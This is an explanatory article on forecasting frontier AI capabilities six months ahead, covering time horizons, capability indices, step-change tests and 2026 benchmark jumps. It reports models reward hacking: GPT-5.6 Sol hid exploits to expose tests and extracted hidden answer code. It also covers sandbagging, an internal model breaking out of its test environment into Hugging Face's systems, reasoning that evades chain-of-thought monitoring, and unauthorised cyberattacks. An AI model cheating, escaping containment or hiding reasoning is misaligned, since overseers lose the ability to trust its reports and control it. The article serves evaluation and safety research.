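# What safety researchers should expect from frontier AI models six months ahead

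## What changes from one frontier model to the next

Short-range AI forecasting means estimating what frontier models will be able to do, and how they will tend to behave, a few months from now. Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability that exists at a given time, such as the newest versions of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Safety researchers test models for dangerous skills, probe developers' safeguards, and design ways to monitor what the models do. They particularly need forecasts because this work often takes months, and other people then apply the results to models that did not exist when it began.

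A test result may not apply even to the final version of the same model. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found a universal jailbreak (a general method of getting past a model's refusals) for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. But AISI could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so nobody outside OpenAI's own testing programme had checked the safeguards that went live. Differences can be much larger over longer gaps. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, describes two models released six months apart that differed by a factor of 40 in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them for certain kinds of malicious request.

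A new model can make safety methods outdated, as well as measurements. Many safety teams monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the step-by-step text it writes while working on a problem. In September 2026 several researchers worried that this monitoring would work less well on OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra. Rediff's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Launch Advanced AI; Astra Sparks Monitoring Concerns* (2026) describes reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a design that moves part of the reasoning into internal computations with no readable output. OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the company was trying to preserve chain-of-thought monitoring.

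### Where the changes come from

Four things can differ between one model and the next: pre-training, reinforcement learning on tasks, the harness, and the computing budget at run time.

In pre-training, the slow part of building a model, a developer trains a neural network to predict the next fragment of text across a huge collection of writing and code. The network learns most of its general knowledge this way. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released more than four months later, on 9 November. A new pre-trained model can still reach the public suddenly, because the developer may already be using it as an internal model, one it has trained but not released. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who stresses that AI companies hold internal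 models more powerful than the public ones.

In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the developer has the model attempt tasks such as repairing a program or solving a mathematical problem, scores the attempts, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer can start a new round from a model it already has, so this is the stage of training most likely to change between two releases a few weeks apart. Reinforcement learning also seems to account for a good deal of recent progress. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, found that frontier models' rate of improvement on its own index nearly doubled after April 2024. That was roughly when developers turned to reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) and put more effort into reinforcement learning, though the timing does not prove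 that these changes caused the faster improvement.

The method's weakness is the score. A model can earn a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend, for instance by editing the test a program has to pass instead of fixing the program. This is called reward hacking, and training reinforces it if the scorer misses it. Habits learned in training can also show up in ordinary use. Zvi's *AI #179 Part 1* collects complaints from users of GPT-5.6 Sol. One user watched it look up the word "they" in five dictionaries while searching for papers on graph theory, and guessed that training had rewarded the model for every web page it retrieved. The user was speculating from outside OpenAI, but a badly chosen score could well produce a quirk like this.

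A harness, which AISI calls a "scaffold", is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a budget during a task. Anyone with access to a model can write a new harness in days, without retraining the model. AISI compared the strongest models in a minimal harness with the best available combination of model and harness on SWE-bench, a set of software engineering problems. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the better harness raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, a new model in a minimal harness did not match the previous generation in its best harness. The gap has since narrowed, but AISI could not tell whether harnesses now matter less or whether scores were nearing the point where the benchmark no longer distinguishes between models. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus attributes much of the advance of early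 2026 to code interpreters, verification tools and harnesses rather than to larger models.

The run-time budget is the quickest thing to change, often by altering a setting. It covers how long the model reasons, how many attempts it makes and how many copies work in parallel. Developers now state the setting when they quote scores. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, it compared the model at its "xhigh" reasoning setting with Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Budgets can also be far larger than an ordinary chat uses. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days to build a working prototype of an operating system, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

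The benefit of a larger budget depends on the model. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that measures what AI models can do, let six models spend up to $10,000 per run on speeding up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimised heavily. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025, made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, from the following spring, achieved genuine improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. These gains are small, but a researcher who had tested only the older pair would have concluded that the money made no difference on this task, and that conclusion would have been out of date in less than a year.

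Within weeks, safety researchers should expect new harnesses, new budgets and probably new rounds of reinforcement learning. Harnesses and budgets can change after a model's release, when the developer has finished testing it.

### Capability and propensity

Capability is what a model can do when it tries and has suitable tools, while propensity is what it tends to do in a given setting, whether or not anyone asked for it. For a driver, capability is how fast she can drive round a closed circuit when asked for her best time, and propensity is how fast she drives to work when she is late and the road is empty. Timing her on the circuit, however many times, would not tell us how she drives to work.

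AISI's results on loss of control cover capability and propensity separately. On capability, success rates on its self-replication tests, which use simplified versions of the steps a model would need to copy itself to other computers, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Models could also sometimes sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when a tester told them to. On propensity, AISI had no evidence at that point of models spontaneously trying to self-replicate or sandbag. Later models have done other harmful things unasked. In July 2026, an internal OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

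A capability test is only as good as its elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, budget or extra training. Weak elicitation produces a low score that looks like inability, and AISI acknowledges that it may generally underestimate what models can do at their best. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an exchange with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues for assuming that every model can escape and copy itself, so that safety doesn't depend on inability at all. He reasons that a safeguard that relies on models being too weak fails all at once, whereas a world that has already dealt with escapes by weaker models can build up its defences gradually. Cotra is less sure that the defences would keep pace, since capable and misaligned systems might coordinate with one another. They disagree mainly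 about how much warning people will get.

### Measuring the distance between models

METR's time horizon expresses capability as a length of task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the current procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful completion times as the length of each task. (For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.) It then chooses a harness for the model on a small development set, runs the model six times on each task in a larger test set, and checks the runs for reward hacking. Finally it fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. The curve can be written as

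p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))),

where p is the predicted chance of success, t is the human working time for the task and β is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve passes through 0.8, and it works out as h divided by 2 to the power 1.39/β. A shallow curve therefore pushes the two points far apart. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and only 27 minutes at 80%, on the older task suite that The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* describes.

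A model's time horizon measures task difficulty by how long the tasks take humans, not how long the model can run unattended. Its chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest.

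The measurement also needs tasks that the model fails, to show where its success rate falls. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and that METR's confidence interval for it ran from 5 to 66 hours. Choices in the analysis then start to affect the estimate too. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

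METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, which most paid work lacks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with records that OpenAI and Google have published of their own staff's use of AI. After adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, he estimates that the 80% horizon on this real work is about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The extrapolated horizons were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR's figures are based on how long generally skilled programmers take, while an expert in the particular field may finish a task up to ten times faster. Correcting for the full tenfold difference still leaves the extrapolated horizons three or four times too long.

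The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers more than software. Epoch AI notes that individual benchmarks saturate within one to three years, so no single test can track the frontier for long. The index combines more than 50 of them. Some models have taken both older and newer tests, so Epoch can estimate the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models on one common scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch refits the index as new results come in, and in November 2026 it moved to a Bayesian model to estimate uncertainty better.

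A high ECI score does not guarantee competence at a job. Also in November, Epoch tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own office. None met the standard Epoch sets for employees, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

### Why six months

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for 352 days after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for nearly as long. Epoch AI counts 17 leaders between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. Some of those changes mean little, because Epoch counts any increase in the estimated score, however small. In one edition of its data, GPT-5.5 Pro is narrowly ahead of Claude Fable 5, and in a later edition the order is reversed. Requiring a larger increase would give fewer leaders and longer leads.

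The pace of releases had not slowed by the end of 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, Fable 5.1 at the start of September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. By Anthropic's own figures, Fable 5.1 scored 56.3% on the coding benchmark FrontierSWE v2, and Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% about ten weeks later. Between 9 and 18 November, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba all launched new models. Meta had released Muse Wonder in October, and its AI chief told reporters that work on larger models had begun, according to The Business Times' *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push* (2026).

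Safety research moves more slowly than frontier models change. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a single model's time horizon, and its investigation of how much AI speeds up research inside Anthropic took months. The top model keeps its lead for a median of seven weeks, so it will change three or four times during a six-month project. Six months is also long enough for a capability to spread to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Since January 2026, the best of these have trailed the closed frontier by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. A capability that researchers study today behind one company's safeguards may therefore be available without those safeguards by the time they publish.

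A researcher planning six months ahead has to ask what a somewhat stronger model could do and what an equally strong model would do under a different objective. Measurements such as the time horizon and the ECI are far more useful for the first question, because forecasters can extend the trend in capability. A developer can reward different behaviour in the next round of reinforcement learning and produce a model with the same index score but different habits. Anthropic already sells one underlying model as both Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards, and Mythos 5.2, which has fewer restrictions on cybersecurity and biology, so a request that Fable blocks may go through on Mythos. Anthropic announced that difference in safeguards, but a developer may not announce a change in what training rewards, and outsiders would then have to find it by testing the model's behaviour again.

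## Telling a step change from a steady trend

In November 2025 METR judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be low-risk, partly because it was on trend. METR had already concluded that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to produce a model that could automate AI research or copy itself outside human control. It estimated the new model's 50% time horizon at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and found no change in architecture or training incentives that mattered for these risks, so it could still rely on its earlier conclusion. METR would have had much less reason to do so if the model had been far ahead of the trend.

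A step change is a gain over a given period that is clearly larger than the earlier trend would predict, even allowing for normal scatter. A claim of a step change has to state the period, because steady progress also produces large gains given enough time.

### A working test

To test a claimed step change, a forecaster fits a line to earlier models' results, works out the range in which the new model should fall, and checks whether it falls outside that range. She then repeats this on other measures.

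For the ECI, Epoch AI publishes most of what this requires. It fits a straight line, score = a + bt, to the reasoning models that led the index when they came out, where t is the date and b, the rate of progress, is 14 points a year. To get a 90% prediction interval for the next leading model, Epoch resamples its data 500 times and refits the line each time, which captures the uncertainty in a and b. It then allows for the scatter of individual models around each line, pools the results and keeps the middle 90%.

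For 12 November 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, the trend line is at 168.0, with an interval from 164.5 to 174.1. To count as a step up, a new leader would have to score above 174, which is six points above the line, or about five months ahead of the trend. The test will therefore miss smaller jumps. The interval is wide partly because Epoch fitted the line to only 13 models, the latest from June. Adding the autumn's models would probably narrow it, but a forecaster would need to leave out the model she is testing, because an outlier pulls the line towards itself.

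The test also gives false alarms. Even if the trend is steady, one new leader in 20 should land above the top of a 90% interval. The index has had about seven new leaders a year, so if their deviations from the line were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm each year would be 30%. One outlier on one measure is therefore weak evidence of a step change.

A second measure helps most when it uses a different kind of task. The ECI and the time horizon both rely heavily on problems that a computer can grade. Developers can train on these directly, so both measures may well jump together while other abilities stay the same. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its suite in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR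 asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

### One jump, a steeper slope or an artefact

A model's result well above the interval may reflect a single jump, after which progress returns to its old rate, the start of a lasting faster trend, or a change in the measurement while models kept improving at the usual pace.

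One model isn't enough to distinguish a single jump from a faster rate of progress. Suppose a new leader scores five points above the ECI trend line. If the next leader, four months later, is also about five points above the old trend, progress has jumped once and resumed its old rate. If the rate has doubled, the next leader should be nearly ten points above. A single jump raises a six-month forecast by five points, while a doubled rate adds another seven.

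The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 seems to have brought both a jump in capabilities and faster progress afterwards. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight candidate curves to each of four measures, then compared how well each curve predicted later results left out of the fit. On the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, the best fit was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, a set of machine learning problems called WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could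 easily have missed a change.

Even an acceleration this large is hard to date. Epoch's date of April 2024 comes from a separate analysis that allowed for a change of slope but not a jump. The 90% confidence interval for that date ran from March 2023 to August 2024, and the interval for the new slope ran from 1.3 to 3.1 times the old one. These estimates draw on 17 leading models over four years, so estimates from two or three models over six months will be much less certain.

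Whether a new model looks like a step change can depend on which trend line it is compared with. Anthropic's Mythos arrived about two months after Claude Opus 4.6 in spring 2026. Benjamin Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it represented about six months of progress in two on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Outside observers converted Anthropic's figures to Epoch's scale and got about 161, which Todd thought slightly too high. Epoch's trend line for early April was at 159.6, with an interval from 156.7 to 164.2, so Mythos was on trend for the industry as a whole. It looked like a jump for Anthropic, which had been behind on the index and may have caught up.

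Todd considered several explanations, including a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. He thought the most likely were a fluke and an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested a model about five times larger, and Anthropic could not keep increasing size at that rate. He proposed waiting to see whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend. Public models remained reasonably consistent with a single jump. But METR reported on Anthropic's internal data in November, and Zvi argues that the unreleased models rule out a single jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old rate, because they keep improving faster than that.

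According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, an ordinary rate of progress afterward would look like an acceleration.

### How smooth gains produce abrupt results

Some tasks give no credit until every step is right. AISI's cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model attacks stage by stage, have roughly this shape. If a task has n steps, the model succeeds at each with probability p, and the steps are independent, then its chance of finishing is p multiplied by itself n times, or pⁿ. For a task with 32 steps, a completion rate of 30% implies

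p = 0.30^(1/32) ≈ 0.963,

and a completion rate of 60% implies p = 0.60^(1/32) ≈ 0.984. The completion rate has doubled, while reliability per step has risen from 96.3% to 98.4%. The effect is much weaker on short tasks.

| Reliability per step | Chance of finishing 5 steps | Chance of finishing 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 3% |
| 95% | 77% | 19% |
| 96.3% | 83% | 30% |
| 98.4% | 92% | 60% |
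| 99% | 95% | 72% |
| 99.5% | 98% | 85% |

A tester who saw only the last column might report a breakthrough somewhere between 95% and 99% accuracy per step, but counting mistakes would show the error rate falling gradually from 5% to 1%.

The calculation is useful for intuition, but real tasks break the independence assumption in several ways. A model can notice a mistake and try again. If it spots every failed step and gets one independent retry at each, it needs only 81% reliability per attempt to finish 32 steps 30% of the time, and 87% to finish them 60% of the time. Another task may contain 31 easy steps and one that the model usually fails, so the completion rate measures that one skill. An early misunderstanding can also ruin every later step.

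METR's results suggest that failures cluster on particular tasks. On about two-thirds of the tasks near its time horizon, GPT-5 either succeeded every time or failed every time. If its failures had been random slips, its success rate would have been close to half on most tasks near that horizon. So 96.3% is an effective average under a simplifying assumption, not a measured reliability.

The time horizon can also make smooth progress look like a jump, because a task that takes humans ten times as long is not always harder for a model by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that it barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost linearly elsewhere. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 with a small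 improvement but needs a much larger one to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued about sudden gains well before anyone measured time horizons. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. The paper listed dozens of such cases. On a set of arithmetic problems, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and then scored well above chance. If dangerous abilities arrived this way, testing current models would give no warning of them.

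Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the suddenness came from the choice of metric. An exact-match score marks an answer wrong if a single digit is wrong, so errors compound as they do in the 32-step task. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits needed correcting, performance improved smoothly with model size. With a larger test set, the smaller models got a few answers exactly right, where a short test had recorded zero. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, both all-or-nothing. Schaeffer and colleagues also made abilities seem to emerge in image models by choosing a harsh enough metric.

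Wei and colleagues had already raised this possibility in 2022 but doubted that it explained every case. Wei later added that exact match is often what people care about, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. In 2024 Du and colleagues compared models by training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, rather than size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a threshold and then improved, even under a smooth metric. Snell and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning smaller models on a task made the ability appear earlier, which can give some advance notice of what larger models will do without fine-tuning.

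Schaeffer and colleagues seem to be right about many of the original examples. Their argument is less reassuring for forecasting, because they chose their smooth metrics after the abilities had appeared. A forecaster has to choose a metric beforehand, and it is not obvious what partial progress would look like on a task such as finding a new kind of software vulnerability.

A jump in a pass-or-fail outcome can matter a great deal for safety even when the underlying skill has grown smoothly. An intruder who completes 31 of the 32 steps in an attack may gain nothing until the last step gives them control of the network. The harm is then the same whether reliability per step rose by two percentage points or 20. At 90% reliability per step, a model finishes the 32-step task only 3% of the time, but an attacker who could run it 20 times without being stopped would have about an even chance of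 at least one success. A safety team that waits for the completion rate to look alarming may therefore wait too long, and counting completed steps gives earlier warning.

### When the measurement changes

Saturation can make an improvement look smaller or larger than it is. Once a model solves nearly every task in a test, the test cannot show another large jump. Time-horizon estimates also become unstable as they approach the length of the longest tasks in the suite. As of March 2026, METR's suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. METR recalculated the horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 after changing every failure on a task under 15 minutes into a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the change could only improve the model's record. The occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve of success rate against task length, so it reached 50%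 at a longer task length.

METR added Mythos to its chart in May with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Todd had expected a 50% horizon of around 40 hours, well above that limit, so he proposed watching the 80% horizon, which he expected to be around six hours. The strongest models remain hard to measure even with a newer suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". METR's newer, longer tasks should help, but a score on the new suite is comparable with an old one only if METR has run both models on the same tasks.

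A model can appear to have suddenly learnt a skill because test questions or answers leaked into its training data, which is called contamination. The usual check is to compare its scores on public and private tasks. About 15% of METR's tasks were public, and leaving them out cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. For most other models the difference was 5 to 10%. The larger drop may be due to contamination, but Anthropic said it had not trained on the tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Most of the nearly five-hour drop came from a handful of research problems about making code or training runs perform better, which Opus 4.6 is generally good at. On one of them, the success rate rose from 0% for Opus 4.5 to 100% for Opus 4.6.

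A change in harness can be mistaken for an improvement in the model. METR picks a harness to suit each model, so two points on its chart may differ in both model and harness. To attribute a jump to the model, a tester needs to run the old and new models in the same harness, and preferably also run each in the harness that suits it best.

A larger token budget (the amount of text a model may read and write during a task) can have the same effect, since a model that runs out of tokens halfway through fails however capable it is. METR checks for this before it publishes. The amount of computing a developer uses for each answer can also matter. In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and, on the same day, GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computing per answer. They score 158.7 and 161.7 on Epoch's index, a difference equal to about two and a half months of progress at the current rate, although the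 confidence intervals overlap. A chart that compared an earlier standard model with a newer Pro model would overstate the speed of progress.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheats

When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it got three very different time horizons from one set of runs, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated (METR, 2026). The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated in its standard harness. In one task, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

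| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

How testers score cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a human 16 hours. It solves two without cheating, fails two and cheats on six. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if cheating counts as success. If the tester discards the cheated runs, the rate is 50%, based on only four tasks.

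Counting cheats as failures measures how often the model does the work as instructed, but it may understate capability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several especially informative long tasks, so very little constrained the upper end of the curve. The top of the resulting interval is almost 900 times the bottom.

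The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of four and a half doublings. At the recent pace of roughly one doubling every four months, the scoring rule alone could create or remove about a year and a half of apparent progress. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the standard figure put the model roughly level with Opus 4.6 and below Mythos. The highest figure would have been a very large step change.

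METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. The trend is weak evidence here, because the question was whether the model had departed from it. The other scores are better evidence, and Epoch's later index is consistent with them. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 161.1 on that index, slightly below the 162.5 of Claude Fable 5, which came out a month earlier, so the index shows no step.

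The result also matters for models trained on different objectives. METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, and training presumably can too. A developer could therefore train a successor that cheats less but is no more capable. Its standard time horizon might still rise sharply because honest attempts had replaced disqualified ones, and the rise would look like a jump in capability.

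### A checklist for a claimed jump

1. State the period, and fit the earlier trend without the new model. Check whether a different starting date for the trend changes the answer.
2. Compare the new score with the prediction interval on at least two measures, one of which uses tasks that a computer cannot easily mark.
3. Rerun the older model on the same version of the test, with the same harness and budget.
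4. Remove the public tasks, then the few tasks on which the new model gained most, and see how much of the jump survives.
5. Read the runs for cheating, and calculate the score with cheats as failures, as successes and left out.
6. If the outcome is pass or fail, look for smoother progress in the individual steps, and assess the danger from the whole outcome.
7. Wait for one or two more leading models before calling the jump a steeper slope. In the meantime, plan for both.

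## Capability jumps recorded within half a year

Frontier models made very uneven progress in 2026. Scores on some tests rose from almost zero to most of the available marks within six months, while Epoch AI's broad index rose only slightly faster than its trend. The largest gains came in unfamiliar games, research mathematics and cyberattack. But the problem set, harness or budget often changed between results, and some of the most widely quoted comparisons use results that aren't comparable.

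### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. Players have to experiment to work out the controls, the goal and how to reach it. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve all of them. The best frontier model scored 0.50% when the test launched in March 2026. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the like-for-like harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

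The test was too new to show much of a trend, but a rise of 62 percentage points in under six months is far too large to be ordinary variation. Much of the gap remained in the summer. GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that METR tested in June, scored only 7.8%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a higher score of 99.9%, obtained with a different harness, the Provider Adapter. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write as it plays. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

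With its reasoning preserved, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, including "none". In the Standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% at the low setting to 62.7% at the maximum. Astra could evidently solve nearly all the games, so its lower scores in the Standard harness were probably due mostly to what it left out of its notes.

The Astra score to compare with Sol's 7.8% is 62.7%, though many people used 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and admits that the outlet's own launch coverage left this out. The 99.9% is more useful for estimating what Astra can do in a product, where customers get OpenAI's own memory features. However, the setup that produced it makes the model harder to supervise, because ARC Prize could not see the reasoning that the adapter preserved.

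ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people, even on games they could solve. In the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize now describes a nearly binary pattern, in which a frontier model plays about as efficiently as a person once it understands a game's mechanics. This makes sudden jumps in scores more likely, since a slightly better grasp of the rules can take a model from failing a game to finishing it. The games are deterministic and have fixed goals, so the jump is weak evidence about performance on messier work.

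### Research mathematics

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. The best Tier 4 score was 48% in May 2026, and Astra scored 97.6% in September. Epoch corrected the problems between those two results. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, Epoch fixed 135 problems across the whole collection and removed twelve, together more than 40% of the total. Scores rose for all models while their ranking stayed much the same, so the old version had probably been marking correct answers wrong.

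Claude Fable 5 already scored about 88% on the corrected Tier 4 in June. The corrected set has 43 problems, so Astra's gain over Fable 5 is about four problems. The rise from 48% to 88% reflects both better models and better marking, and separating the two effects would require testing the same model on the original and corrected sets.

The original set of 48 problems allows a cleaner comparison for the previous half-year. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of them, or 13%, in autumn 2025. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 38%, or about 18 problems, by the following spring. Epoch had fixed issues with two problems in January, and GPT-5 Pro solved a slightly different six when Epoch ran it again. A difference of one or two problems therefore means little, but the gain of about 12 is much larger.

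OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 original problems, so contamination could inflate its models' scores. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the problems that Epoch holds back. Contamination would produce a difference in the opposite direction, and Epoch did not consider this difference statistically significant.

Harnesses complicate these comparisons too. Epoch AI warns in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* that OpenAI's own results may differ from Epoch's because OpenAI used a stronger internal harness, more computing or a different subset of problems. Tier 4 also has almost no room left above 97.6%, so it won't show another leap in mathematics if models make one in early 2027.

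### A 32-step network attack

AISI built a simulated corporate network, "The Last Ones", that takes 32 steps to capture, from initial reconnaissance to full control, and estimates that a human would need 20 hours to do it. Models had progressed fairly steadily on it up to February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16.

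In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, completing it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. That average equals the best single run by any of the seven earlier models in AISI's original study of the range. AISI then tested a newer version of the same model, which finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

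Ten attempts is a small sample. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true completion rate between 7% and 65%, and six in ten with a rate between 26% and 88%. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the newer one would still come out at least this far ahead by chance nearly one time in five. The average number of steps completed is more informative, because each attempt is scored from 0 to 32 instead of as a pass or a fail.

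The steps may also differ in difficulty. If a model were equally likely to complete every step and each attempt ended at the first failure, one that averaged 16 steps would finish about two attempts in ten, and one that averaged 22 would finish four or five. Opus 4.6 never finished, and the first Mythos checkpoint finished three times. Chance could explain both shortfalls, but harder steps near the end of the attack would produce the same pattern.

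Opus 4.6 gained about six steps from a tenfold larger token budget, as much as Mythos gained over Opus 4.6 at the same budget. An attacker with an older model and more money could therefore make up some of the difference. AISI saw no plateau up to 100 million tokens and expects Mythos would improve further with more.

OpenAI caught up with the first Mythos checkpoint within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had finished the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and AISI later put the figure at 3 of 10. So a developer's lead in a dangerous capability can be shorter than the time defenders need to prepare.

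These networks are easier targets than most real ones. They have no active defenders or defensive tools, and a model starts with access to the network and is not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos can attack small, weakly defended systems once it is inside, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI planned to add defences to its ranges. As of late November 2026, it had announced no range results for the autumn's models. Its September post on Astra covered propensity, specifically how often the model carried out unauthorised attacks.

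### How fast cyber horizons are growing

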